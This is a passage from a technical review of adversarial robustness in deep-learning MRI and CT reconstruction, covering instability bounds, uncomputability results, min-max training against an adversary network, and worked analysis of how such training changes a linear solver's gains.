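for all pairs of sufficiently sparse images, with a fixed constant $C$. The required amplification is then never more than $C$. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the assumption simply excludes the difficult pairs. If $C$ is 5, for example, the healthy image and the image with the lesion cannot both be sparse enough, so the guarantee does not promise accurate recovery of both.

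### Why does random noise seldom do the same harm?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, ordinary scanner noise rarely points close to the direction that harms a method most. Let $\delta$ be a random perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ that is equally likely to point in any direction of an $m$-dimensional measurement space. Its squared components along $m$ perpendicular directions add up to $\epsilon^2$, and by symmetry each averages $\epsilon^2/m$. The typical component along one fixed direction is therefore $\epsilon/\sqrt{m}$. For $m = 17{,}178$, which is about 17% of the k-space of a 320-by-320 image, this is $1/131$ of the norm.

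Suppose that a method has a gain of 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The worst perturbation causes an error of $10\epsilon$. Random noise of the same norm typically causes an error of

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{10^2 + 17{,}177}{17{,}178}} \approx 1.003\,\epsilon$$

A test with random noise would almost certainly miss the weak direction.

The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error from random noise shrinks if many directions have a high gain. If a tenth of the directions had a gain of 10 and the rest had a gain of 1, random noise of size $\epsilon$ would typically cause an error of $3.3\epsilon$. For a network and small perturbations, the relevant gains are the singular values of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the data. The worst-case error depends on the largest singular value, while the typical error from random noise depends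 on their root mean square.

In exact inversion of a complete CT scan, the root-mean-square gain is close to the largest gain. For the singular values given earlier for a disc, cut off at $m = 399$, it is about 82% of the largest, because most directions represent fine detail and have a high gain. The amplified noise makes every image grainy, so it is hard to overlook, whereas a network with high gain in only a few directions can pass all the usual tests.

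Gottschling and colleagues nevertheless argue that instabilities and hallucinations are not rare events. Under the conditions of their instability theorem, they prove that any noise with a positive probability density everywhere has a non-zero chance of causing them, and that for some Gaussian noise with a small mean, the chance is as close to 1 as one likes. Both results are weaker than they sound. A non-zero chance can be tiny; with 17,178 measurements, the chance that even a tenth of the noise's norm points along a given direction is less than 1 in $10^{36}$. The chance of harm can be brought close to 1 simply by centring the Gaussian on a harmful perturbation and making its spread small enough. Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem does not specify the size of the variance. A more specialised version allows the variance to shrink as $m$ grows, but it too needs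 a mean close to a harmful perturbation to make harm near-certain.

In experiments, zero-mean Gaussian noise caused Deep MRI, the heart-imaging network, to remove a feature from an image. AUTOMAP produced severe artefacts when the noise had a small mean based on worst-case perturbations computed for a different image. So a perturbation computed for one image can also harm the reconstruction of another, and a systematic error in the same direction could affect many scans. The AUTOMAP experiment doesn't show that any scanner has such an error.

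### How does this differ from classification?

Antun and colleagues point out that a classifier has to learn a discontinuous function. If a picture gradually changes from a cat to a fire truck, the label must jump somewhere along the way, and near this decision boundary an arbitrarily small change can flip it. Reconstruction has no such boundary. The usual reconstruction networks are continuous functions, and halving a small perturbation roughly halves the change in the image.

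Classification and reconstruction also differ in how a small change to the input affects the correct answer. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier's new label is wrong. In the lesion example, the altered data $Ax + Ad$ are exactly the data that a patient with the lesion would have produced. The reconstruction is right for that patient but wrong for the actual one, and it is impossible to tell from the data which patient was scanned.

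The lower bound does not explain every failure. Gottschling and colleagues, for example, describe AUTOMAP's artefacts as completely nonphysical. No patient looks like that, so the network did not have to produce such images to be accurate on real patients. Training could in principle remove these failures without any loss of accuracy.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

Antun and colleagues called it paradoxical that deep learning produces unstable methods for problems that have stable solutions. Approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network can closely imitate any continuous function, including a stable reconstruction method, but not that an algorithm can find the right weights. Colbrook and colleagues prove that in some cases no algorithm can find them.

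They consider networks that solve sparse reconstruction problems such as

$$\min_x \ \lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax-y\|_2$$

A computer cannot store most matrices exactly, so the training algorithm receives approximations of $A$ and $y$. It may request any finite precision it likes. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, sets out the theorem in full. For every whole number $K \ge 3$ and every $L$, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which accurate networks exist, but with these limits on computing them:

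- No algorithm can produce networks that are accurate to $K$ digits across the class. Randomised algorithms cannot do so with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but any such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training data.
- An algorithm can reach $K-2$ digits with only $L$ training data.

A problem with two unknowns, minimising $|x_1| + |x_2|$ subject to $x_1 + (1+t)x_2 = 1$, illustrates how this can happen. If $t$ is slightly above zero, the solution is close to $(0,1)$, and if $t$ is slightly below zero, it is $(1,0)$. An algorithm that receives only approximations of $t$ may never be able to determine which side of zero $t$ is on, however many digits it reads.

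Colbrook also reports a numerical test with a 19-by-20 matrix and 8,000 training samples. In a case where the theory rules out an error below 0.1, two types of network had errors of 0.30 and 0.26, and more precise input did not reduce the errors. In a case where that lower limit is 0.000001, the errors were about 0.000003 and 0.0000015.

For medical imaging, this barrier seems less important than the null-space bound. The theorem concerns the distance to the exact solution of an optimisation problem, which is itself only an estimate of the patient's anatomy. The problem classes are specially constructed, and for large $K$ the unreachable accuracy is far finer than any doctor needs. The theorem also does not show that uncomputability causes the instability of existing MRI networks. A few lines of algebra give the null-space bound, which explains at least part of that instability.

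Related results exist for other tasks. According to *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), any training procedure with a fixed network architecture gives inaccurate or unstable classifiers for many simple problems, even though classifiers that are both accurate and stable exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the training loss of a certain shallow network. This result concerns the weights and does not settle whether an algorithm can find different weights that give nearly the same function.

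The theorems also leave room for positive results. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) stresses that reconstruction networks "can and cannot be computed under different conditions", and Colbrook and colleagues identify one set of conditions under which they can. If $A$ has a version of the robust null space property, their algorithm constructs a network called a FIRENET (Fast Iterative REstarted NETwork). Its error is at most a constant times

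$$\delta + e^{-n}$$

where the number of layers is proportional to $n$, and $\delta$ limits the sum of the measurement noise and the image's distance from the nearest sparse image. Colbrook and colleagues also ran a worst-case search against a FIRENET itself, and its reconstructions remained stable. However, a FIRENET is an unrolled solver for the optimisation problem above. The algorithm constructs it from $A$ and a description of the expected sparsity, without any example scans, so a FIRENET has the same weakness as compressed sensing. A lesion that does not fit the sparsity model increases $\delta$, and the guarantee then allows the network to miss it.

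## How does training against an adversary network work?

A FIRENET is stable because of the algorithm that constructs it. Min-max training instead keeps an ordinary network design and changes the loss to penalize a network if a small perturbation ruins its images.

### The min-max loss

The method comes from image classification. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its average loss $L$ on labelled images. Adversarial training reduces the average loss under the most harmful perturbation of each image:

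$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, c\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the correct label and $p$ is the choice of norm. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it on the attacked images. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) traces the idea to Szegedy and colleagues.

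Raj and colleagues add the perturbation to the measurements instead of the image, and keep the error on clean data in the loss. If $\ell(x,\delta) = \|f(Ax+\delta;\theta)-x\|^2$ is the squared error under a perturbation $\delta$, their training problem is

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell(x,0) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x,\delta)\Big]$$

The loss is the ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times the robust risk for noiseless data. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and a very large $\lambda$ makes the loss depend almost entirely on the worst case. Some versions drop the ordinary error, as *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) does in its main comparison.

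In the lesion example, this loss can change which method is best. The method that restores the lesion perfectly can have an error of 1 under a perturbation of norm 0.1, while the one that draws it at half strength in every image always has an error of 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is $\lambda$ for the accurate method and $0.25(1+\lambda)$ for the stable one. The accurate method has the lower loss in ordinary training, but the stable one has the lower loss here when $\lambda$ is above $1/3$.

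### Finding the perturbation during training

The inner maximum is the difficult part because it changes whenever $\theta$ does. The most accurate way to find it is to run projected gradient ascent for each measurement in each training step. Each ascent step needs a forward and a backward pass through $f$. With 10 ascent steps, plus one pair of passes each for the clean and perturbed terms, training needs 12 pairs per image, compared with one in ordinary training.

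Raj and colleagues call this intractable for a large dataset, but that now looks too pessimistic, at least for networks of moderate size. Saberi and colleagues trained an unrolled MRI network with 10 search steps per image in about 20 hours, although they perturbed the zero-filled image rather than the raw data.

A version that needs less compute takes a single gradient step. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* uses one step to find its worst-case shifts in k-space position. A single step from $\delta = 0$ follows the gradient $2J^T(f(y)-x)$, where $J$ is the network's Jacobian. The direction of this gradient depends on the error the network already makes on clean data, so it may be far from the direction with the highest gain.

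Another cheap option is a common perturbation, which is the same for all measurements. It moves the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x,0) + \lambda\,\ell(x,\delta)\big]$$

There is now only one vector to find, and it can carry over from one training step to the next. But it can be much weaker than separate perturbations. Suppose that there are 100 training images, and that for each of them $f$ has a gain of 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others, with the sensitive directions of different images orthogonal. If we ignore the clean error, separate perturbations cause an average squared error of $100\epsilon^2$. A common perturbation has to divide its squared norm of $\epsilon^2$ among the 100 directions, so it causes an average of at most $1.99\epsilon^2$, and training against it would barely differ from training with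 random noise.

Raj and colleagues use a common perturbation in their theorem on linear solvers but reject it for deep networks, because it need not be the worst case for any of the measurements. The example above is extreme, though. If the sensitive directions are similar across images, a common perturbation can do a lot of harm. Wang and Yu cite a finding that a single small perturbation can fool a classifier across natural images.

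Raj and colleagues propose using a second network to produce the perturbations. This adversary network $G$, with parameters $\phi$, takes the measurements $y$ and outputs a perturbation $G(y;\phi)$ with the same dimensions as $y$. Training adjusts $\phi$ to increase the reconstruction error, so $G$ learns which perturbations harm which measurements, and the search does not have to start over for every image. Once trained, $G$ can attack a new measurement with a single forward pass.

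How strong can such attacks be? If $G$ stays within the budget, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x,\delta)\big] \ \le\ \max_\phi \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x, G(Ax;\phi))\big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x,\delta)\Big]$$

The left side is the common perturbation. $G$ can always match it by ignoring its input, which a fully connected network does if its last layer has zero weights and biases equal to $\delta$. The right side is the robust risk. An adversary network is therefore at least as strong as a common perturbation and at most as strong as separate searches, if training finds the best $\phi$. However, reducing the middle quantity does not guarantee a lower robust risk.

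Raj and colleagues expect a well-trained $G$ to output the optimal perturbation for each $y$. It can do so only if the data determine the image. When two images have the same data, a search that uses the true image can push each reconstruction away from its own target. $G$ receives only $y$, so it gives both images the same perturbation. Accelerated MRI has large null spaces, so even with a perfect $G$, the loss could be lower than the robust risk.

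### The penalty on the size of the perturbation

Nothing in an ordinary network keeps $\|G(y)\|_2$ below $\epsilon$. Raj and colleagues replace the constraint with a hinge penalty, which is zero within the budget and grows outside it. With $y = Ax$, their final objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell(x,0) + \lambda_1\,\ell\big(x, G(y)\big) + \lambda_2 \max\{0,\ \|G(y)\|_2^2 - \epsilon\}\Big]$$

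The weight $\lambda_2$ must be negative so that an oversized perturbation lowers the objective, which $G$'s parameters are chosen to maximise. The penalty does not depend on $\theta$, so it has no direct effect on the training of $f$.

The hinge compares the squared norm with $\epsilon$, not with $\epsilon^2$, so it starts to act at a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This is about 1.41 for $\epsilon = 2$ and 1.73 for $\epsilon = 3$, the two values that Raj and colleagues use. Their tests limit the norm itself to $\epsilon$, so a network trained with $\epsilon = 2$ and tested at $\epsilon = 2$ is tested on perturbations up to 41% larger than the radius at which the training penalty began. For $\epsilon$ below 1, the penalty starts at a radius larger than the test limit. For example, it starts at 0.1 when $\epsilon = 0.01$.

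A penalty also does not guarantee that $G$ stays within this radius. Suppose that $f$ makes no error on clean data and multiplies a perturbation of norm $r$ by a gain $g$. The terms that depend on $G$ are then

$$\lambda_1 g^2 r^2 - |\lambda_2| \max\{0,\ r^2 - \epsilon\}$$

If $g^2$ is larger than $|\lambda_2|/\lambda_1$, this expression keeps growing with $r$ and the penalty never stops it. In the experiment on handwritten digits, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = -0.1$, so the threshold is a gain of only 0.32. The measurement matrix there roughly preserves norms, which means that an accurate network needs a gain of about 1 to tell typical images apart. Taken literally, then, the formula is too weak to hold $G$ at $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the perturbations would grow until the network's response levelled off or training ended. (If the code averages the squared error over the 784 pixels instead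 of adding it up, the threshold rises to about 9, and the penalty is far more effective.)

The penalty in Antun and colleagues' attack has much the same problem, which Genzel and colleagues avoided by using a hard constraint. An adversary network can also have a hard constraint. Wang and Yu limit each pixel's change by ending their generator with a tanh layer, whose outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, and multiplying the result by $\epsilon$. They note that a suitable normalisation layer would enforce a limit in other norms.

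### The training algorithm

Training starts with the clean term alone. The parameters of $f$ are random at this stage, so attacking it gives essentially random perturbations, and Raj and colleagues report that $f$ then diverges. After some initial epochs (passes through the training set), when $f$ gives reasonable images, they switch on the adversarial term. Each iteration then works as follows:

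1. Take a mini-batch of 128 images with their measurements and divide it into $K = 4$ parts of 32. Start from the $G$ and $f$ of the previous iteration.
2. Keep $f$ fixed and update $G$ on one part, to increase $\lambda_1\|f(y+G(y))-x\|^2 + \lambda_2\max\{0, \|G(y)\|_2^2-\epsilon\}$.
3. Use the updated $G$ to compute perturbations for the same 32 measurements, and store them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other parts, each time continuing with the latest $G$.
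5. Join the four sets of stored perturbations. Keep them fixed and update $f$ on the whole mini-batch, to reduce the clean error plus $\lambda_1$ times the perturbed error.
6. Pass the new $f$ and the last $G$ to the next iteration.

Dividing the images into groups of 32 makes the attack stronger, because $G$ attacks each group just after being updated on it, while briefly specialised to those images. Storing the perturbations straight away matters because updates on later groups may make $G$ worse on earlier ones.

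Step 5 treats the perturbations as constants, although the worst perturbation depends on $f$. This is valid if the perturbations are the worst ones, because by Danskin's theorem, under mild conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function with the maximiser held fixed. If $G$ finds weaker perturbations, the update of $f$ follows the gradient of a different, easier loss.

The printed algorithm uses the exact maximum over $G$ in step 2 and the exact minimum over $f$ in step 5. In practice, Raj and colleagues update both with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001. If each part gets one gradient step, the four updates of $G$ together need one pass through $f$ per image, and the update of $f$ needs two. The total is three passes plus the computation for running $G$, compared with 12 passes for a 10-step search. A common perturbation with one gradient step per mini-batch would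 also need three passes.

The other settings vary between the three sets of images:

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Clinical CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28 | 64 × 64, three colours | 512 × 512 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 160,000 | 884, including validation |
| Measurements per image | 100 | 1,000 | 143 views |
| Reconstruction network $f$ | 4 convolution and 3 transposed convolution layers | 6 convolution and 4 transposed convolution layers | FBPConvNet |
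| Fully connected layers in $G$ | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| $\lambda_1$ | 1 | 3 | not stated |
| $\lambda_2$ | −0.1 | −1 | not stated |
| $\epsilon$ in training | 2 | 3 | not stated |

Raj and colleagues chose these weights and budgets by trial and error. Too large a budget harms the reconstruction of clean data, and too small a budget gives little robustness. The digit images have pixel values between $-1$ and 1, and most pixels are near one end of that range, so an image has a norm of about 27. If the measurement matrix roughly preserves norms, a perturbation of norm 1.41 is about 5% of the norm of the data, and one of norm 2 is about 7%.

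### Generative adversarial networks and adversarial regularisers

Raj and colleagues compare their set-up to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which also trains two networks against each other. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. Users usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator, whereas in min-max training developers keep $f$ and can either discard $G$ or reuse it as a fast attack. Min-max training also has no equivalent end point at which $G$ becomes harmless, because some images produce such similar data that no $f$ can reconstruct both accurately under attack.

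GANs are also used in reconstruction, which makes the terminology confusing. *Data and Physics driven Deep Learning Models for Fast MRI Reconstruction* (2024) describes MRI methods in which the generator is the reconstruction network itself. It takes a zero-filled image and outputs a reconstruction, which the discriminator compares with fully sampled images. *Adversarially learned iterative reconstruction for imaging inverse problems* (2021) does something similar for CT, with a critic that scores images and is updated several times for each update of the reconstruction network. Neither the discriminator nor the critic changes the measurements, so this training does not directly make a network robust to perturbations. It may even make the network less robust. Drawing a lesion at half strength is a stable compromise, but a discriminator could learn to recognise such washed-out details as fake,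 which would push the network to draw them either fully or not at all.

An adversarial regulariser is a network trained to give low scores to good images and high scores to poor reconstructions. A solver then uses the score as a penalty in place of the $\|\nabla x\|_1$ term in TV minimisation. The "adversary" here again scores images and never produces a perturbation, so the method has only its name in common with training against an adversary network. *Benchmarking learned algorithms for computed tomography image reconstruction tasks* (2024) includes two methods of this type, which took about 50 to 75 hours to train for each CT task.

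### Weaknesses of the adversary network

The inequality above assumes the best possible $G$, and training may not get close to that. $G$ receives the measurements but no information about the current weights of $f$, so every update of $f$ makes $G$ slightly out of date. Wang and Yu had this problem with classifiers in 2019, using nearly the same loss. When they updated both networks simultaneously, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could settle at a point where the generator seemed impossible to improve, although a few more gradient steps would have made its attacks stronger.

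They remedied this by giving the generator five gradient steps on each mini-batch before each update of the classifier. They also added a penalty on the squared norm of the generator's gradient to the classifier's loss. The penalty discourages classifier updates after which the generator can easily raise the loss again, and without it the two networks can zigzag. For handwritten digits, they obtained more robustness by running five generator updates of five steps each. This took 25 steps, compared with 10 for the gradient search in their comparison, so the adversary network no longer had the advantage of using fewer steps. Raj and colleagues' $G$ also gets extra updates, from the $K = 4$ parts, but each update uses different images.

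Wang and Yu mention an alternative by Lee and colleagues, whose generator takes the classifier's gradient as input. This gives the generator information about the current classifier, but it also makes the generator's output depend on the classifier's weights, which complicates the updates.

Another danger is that $f$ becomes robust to the perturbations that $G$ produces and to few others. According to *AdvFoolGen* (2021), generated attacks on classifiers typically occupy a fairly small subspace. Saberi and colleagues note that network-based attacks often do less damage than iterative ones, and that their main advantage is faster training. Wang and Yu found that their defence worked about as well as training with projected gradient search, but they compared the two against black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the classifier's parameters. The robust risk allows a perturbation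 computed from the network's own gradients, which is a harder test. Raj and colleagues test their networks this way, using projected gradient ascent instead of $G$, so their results do not depend on the strength of $G$'s attacks.

$G$ is also hard to use on full-size scans because a fully connected layer that links $m$ measurements to $m$ outputs has $m^2$ weights. That is 10,000 weights for the digits and a million for the faces. In the CT experiment, 143 views with about 725 readings each (enough to span the diagonal of the image) would give about 104,000 measurements and over 10 billion weights per layer.

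Narrower hidden layers avoid this, and Raj and colleagues presumably used them for CT. But if the last hidden layer has 1,000 units, every perturbation is a fixed vector plus a combination of 1,000 others, so $G$ can reach at most 1,000 of the 104,000 dimensions at any one time. Later updates can change which dimensions $G$ reaches, but $f$ may meanwhile become sensitive again in those that $G$ no longer reaches.

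A convolutional $G$ would scale much better, because its number of weights does not depend on the size of the data. For single-coil MRI, it could take the zero-filled image, output an image $r$ and add $Ar$ to the data. In principle, this excludes no perturbations, since every perturbation of the data equals $Ar$ for some complex-valued $r$. In CT, the same design would miss perturbations outside the range of $A$, so a $G$ that works directly on the sinogram would be better.

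Few later reconstruction methods seem to use learned attack generators. Most training methods from 2025 and 2026 compute perturbations from gradients, as Saberi and colleagues do. Theoretical work has also concentrated on gradient attacks. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, derives bounds on how well unrolled networks perform on new images under single-step gradient attacks. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) makes worst-case training tractable in another way, by approximating the distance that limits how far the data may be perturbed. The method most similar to Raj and colleagues' is in image segmentation, where *Exploring lightweight knowledge distillation with adversarial attack* describes a U-Net that generates perturbations while another network learns to outline coronary arteries.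 These perturbations are visible and imitate effects such as sensor noise and patient movement.

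## What does min-max training do to a linear solver?

Nobody has a formula for what min-max training does to a deep network, but Raj and colleagues derive one for a linear solver, which reconstructs $\hat{x} = By$ with a single matrix $B$ (Theorem 1). The trained linear solver inverts $A$ exactly in the directions where $A$ is strong and limits the gain in the directions where $A$ is weak. How far this carries over to real scans depends on two assumptions, one about the images and one about the perturbation.

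### From the loss to a list of gains

The theorem uses a common perturbation, so the training problem for a linear solver is

$$\min_B \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|BAx-x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|B(Ax+\delta)-x\|_2^2\Big]$$

It also assumes white images, whose components are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. Expanding the perturbed error gives

$$\|(BA-I)x\|_2^2 + 2(B\delta)^T(BA-I)x + \|B\delta\|_2^2$$

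The middle term averages to zero over the images, because $x$ has mean zero and $\delta$ does not depend on it. For white images, the first term averages to $\|BA-I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $BA-I$. The last term is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction that $B$ amplifies most, and it then equals $\epsilon^2\|B\|_2^2$, where $\|B\|_2$ is the solver's largest gain. Dividing everything by $1+\lambda$ leaves

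$$\min_B \ \|BA-I\|_F^2 + h\|B\|_2^2, \qquad h = \frac{\lambda\epsilon^2}{1+\lambda}$$

So $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ matter only through $h$. The weight $\lambda$ has a limited effect because $h$ is already $\epsilon^2/2$ at $\lambda = 1$ and can never exceed $\epsilon^2$. Increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to infinity has no more effect than increasing the budget $\epsilon$ by 41%.

The best $B$ uses the same singular directions as $A$. Raj and colleagues show this by optimising the left and right singular vectors of $B$ in turn, but there is a shorter argument. Flipping the signs of $v_i$ and $u_i$ together leaves $A$ unchanged. In these coordinates, the flip reverses the sign of every entry of $B$ that links direction $i$ to another direction, and the loss stays the same. Averaging the two versions of $B$ removes those entries, and because the loss is convex, the average is at least as good as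 the original. Repeating this for every $i$ leaves only one gain $q_i$ for each singular direction. A null-space direction has no partner $u_i$, so averaging removes all of its entries, and the solver always returns zero in that direction.

Let $s_i$ be the non-zero singular values of $A$. Apart from a constant for the null space, the loss is now

$$\sum_i (1-q_is_i)^2 + h\max_i q_i^2$$

The penalty depends only on the largest gain. Suppose that this gain is $r$. Every other gain up to $r$ is then free, so the best choice for direction $i$ is the exact inverse $1/s_i$ if that is below $r$, and $r$ otherwise. Only $r$ remains to be found, and setting the derivative to zero gives the ceiling

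$$q = \frac{\sum s_i}{\sum s_i^2 + h}$$

where both sums run over the capped directions. To find out which directions those are, start with the weakest and keep adding the next weakest until $q$ is at least as large as $1/s_i$ for every direction left over. The loss is strictly convex in $r$, so there is only one solution.

With $h = 0$, nothing limits the gains, and the best solver is the pseudo-inverse, which has a gain of $1/s_i$ for every $i$. *Data-Driven Filter Design for Flexible and Noise-Robust Tomographic Imaging* (2026) derives the same baseline for a learned tomography filter trained without noise or a penalty.

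### Worked gains for two pixels

Raj and colleagues' argument about ill-conditioning uses a matrix with singular values 1 and $a$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives $h = 0.005$. If only the gain in the weak direction has to be capped, that gain is $a/(a^2+h)$.

| $a$ | Exact gain $1/a$ | One-direction formula | Gain after min-max training | Share of the weak component kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
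| 0.5 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.1% |

At $a = 0.5$, training barely changes the solver. At $a = 0.01$, it reduces the gain by a factor of 51, and the solver loses 98% of that component of the image. The trained gain is 1.96 in both cases, but at $a = 0.5$ the exact gain was already low, while at $a = 0.01$ the data are so faint compared with the perturbation that the solver mostly discards them. The change between these two behaviors comes near $a = \sqrt{h} \approx 0.07$, where the gain reaches its maximum of about 7.

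For $a = 0.01$, the min-max loss is 100 with exact inversion and 1.96 after min-max training. A solver that ignores the weak pixel completely has a loss of 2.01, so nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring that pixel rather than reconstructing it more stably.

The last row of the table exposes a gap in the paper's own example. Raj and colleagues use the one-direction formula and let $a$ approach zero, which sends the gain to zero as well. But the theorem requires the capped gain to be the largest one, and at $a = 0.001$ the formula gives 0.2, below the strong direction's gain of 1. The penalty then falls on the strong direction, so a gain of 0.2 in the weak direction saves nothing. The best solver caps both directions together, at

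$$q = \frac{1+0.001}{1+0.000001+0.005} \approx 0.996$$

This happens whenever $a$ is below about 0.005. The difference in loss is tiny (2.006 instead of 2.009), and the paper's main point still holds, since 0.996 is far below the exact gain of 1,000. However, the filter has a different shape, because the gain levels off near 1 as a direction gets weaker instead of falling toward 0.

Raj and colleagues attribute the effect of training to the conditioning of $A$, and test deep networks on random Gaussian matrices and less well-conditioned cosine-transform matrices. But in the formula, the size of the singular values relative to the budget matters more than their ratio. If both singular values are 0.01, the condition number is 1, yet training reduces both gains from 100 to 3.8. Measuring the same data in larger units would produce such a matrix, so the perturbation budget must be converted to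 those units too.

The number of weak directions matters as well. If $m$ capped directions all have singular value $s$, the ceiling is

$$q = \frac{s}{s^2 + h/m}$$

With 1,000 directions at $s = 0.01$ and the same budget of 0.1, the gain is 95, close to the exact gain of 100. A higher gain improves the reconstruction in all 1,000 directions, while a single perturbation has a norm of only 0.1 to divide among them. Protection like that in the two-pixel example requires $\epsilon^2$ to grow in proportion to the number of directions, as it does when the budget is a fixed percentage of the norm of the data.

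### The linear simulation

Raj and colleagues checked the theorem numerically. They drew 50,000 white signals with 20 components and a random 10-by-20 Gaussian matrix, and replaced two of the matrix's ten singular values with 0.001 and 0.0001. They then trained a one-layer linear network with $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and compared the trained matrix $\hat{B}$ with the matrix $B$ from the formula. The paper's introduction mentions a learned generator of perturbations, but the experiment's printed objective has a single $\delta$, so the experiment tests the theorem and not the generator.

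The two matrices were close, with a relative difference of 0.024 in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) and 0.034 in the spectral norm. The condition numbers were 19.23 for $B$ and 19.31 for $\hat{B}$.

Another of their measures, the ratio of the two solvers' errors on clean data, is much less informative. This ratio, $\|I-BA\|_F / \|I-\hat{B}A\|_F$, was 0.99936. With 20 unknowns and 10 measurements, the null space has 10 dimensions, which no linear solver can recover from white signals. They contribute 10 to the squared norm for both matrices. The two very weak directions add almost 2 more, so both squared norms are close to 12 as long as the solvers roughly recover the eight strong directions. Even a network that returned zero for every input would have a squared norm of only 20 and a ratio of 0.77.

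The simulation also seems to fall into the case that the two-pixel example overlooks. For the two weak singular values, the formula gives a ceiling of

$$\frac{0.0011}{0.00000101+0.005} \approx 0.22$$

Raj and colleagues do not list the other eight singular values, but for a random matrix of this shape they typically lie between about 0.4 and 2.4. Their exact gains would then be about 0.4 or more, so a ceiling of 0.22 would not be the largest gain. The true optimum would cap the gains in the weak directions and at least one strong direction, probably at a level between 1 and 2.5, and its condition number would usually be below 6. The reported condition number of 19 suggests that both matrices had gains below that level in the weak directions.

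If so, it is less clear what the close match shows, because correcting the gains there barely reduces the loss. Raising both weak gains from 0.22 to 2 lowers it by about 0.008, out of a total of about 24. The experiment confirms the formula where it amounts to exact inversion, but it is a poor test of the ceiling, which is the interesting part of the theorem.

### What white images leave out

In a white image, the measured components carry no information about the unmeasured ones, so the optimal solver returns zero in the null space, and training against perturbations cannot change this. In real images, the measured components do carry such information, and networks use it to fill in the null space. The theorem therefore does not cover the instability that arises when different images produce nearly the same data.

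Single-coil MRI shows how much this leaves out. All its non-zero singular values can be scaled to 1, so the solver caps all $m$ of them at

$$q = \frac{m}{m+h}$$

If the budget is 5% of the norm of the data and $\lambda = 1$, then $h = 0.00125\,m$ and the gain is 0.9988. According to the theorem, min-max training should therefore change almost nothing in single-coil MRI. But deep networks for single-coil MRI amplify small perturbations, and training can reduce this only by changing how they fill in the null space.

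Krainovic and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the images lie in a known subspace. An image is $x = Uc$, where $U$ has orthonormal columns and $c$ is a short list of random coefficients. The relevant singular values are now those of $AU$ instead of $A$. Suppose the subspace contains the lesion from the earlier example, whose data have a norm of 0.1. Then $AU$ has a singular value of 0.1 or less, even though every non-zero singular value of $A$ is 1. A linear solver can now reconstruct parts of the null space, but only with a high gain. The problem of similar data thus becomes a problem of small singular values, so the analysis of gains applies.

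A smaller change is to let the white components have unequal variances. If the image's component in direction $i$ has variance $\Pi_i$, the same derivation gives a ceiling of

$$q = \frac{\sum \Pi_i s_i}{\sum \Pi_i s_i^2 + h}$$

In the two-pixel problem with $a = 0.1$, reducing the variance of the weak component from 1 to 0.1 lowers its gain from 6.67 to 1.67. Natural images have less energy in fine detail than in coarse features, so the solver loses fine detail sooner than the table of gains suggests.

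### A separate perturbation for each measurement

The other assumption, that all images share the same perturbation, makes the middle term of the expanded error vanish. If $\delta$ can differ between images, the term remains, because the worst $\delta$ makes $B\delta$ add to the error that the solver already makes on each image. Krainovic and colleagues study this case, minimising the robust risk without a separate term for clean data.

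They first simplify the inner maximum. If $e$ is the solver's error before the attack, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|e + B\delta\|_2^2 \ = \min_{\mu \ge \|B\|_2^2} \ \mu\epsilon^2 + e^T\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{\mu}BB^T\Big)^{-1}e$$

This replaces a search over every measurement with a search over one number, $\mu$. The best $\mu$ still depends on $e$, and therefore on the image. In a problem with many dimensions, however, the last term is nearly the same for every image, so Krainovic and colleagues conjecture that a single $\mu$ is enough. For white coefficients $c$ and no random noise, the directions then separate, and the problem is to minimise

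$$\mu\epsilon^2 + \sum_i \frac{(1-q_is_i)^2}{1-q_i^2/\mu}$$

The solution is

$$q_i = \min(\mu s_i,\ 1/s_i)$$

Strong directions still get exact inversion. Below $s = 1/\sqrt{\mu}$, the gain falls in proportion to $s$, so weak directions fade out.

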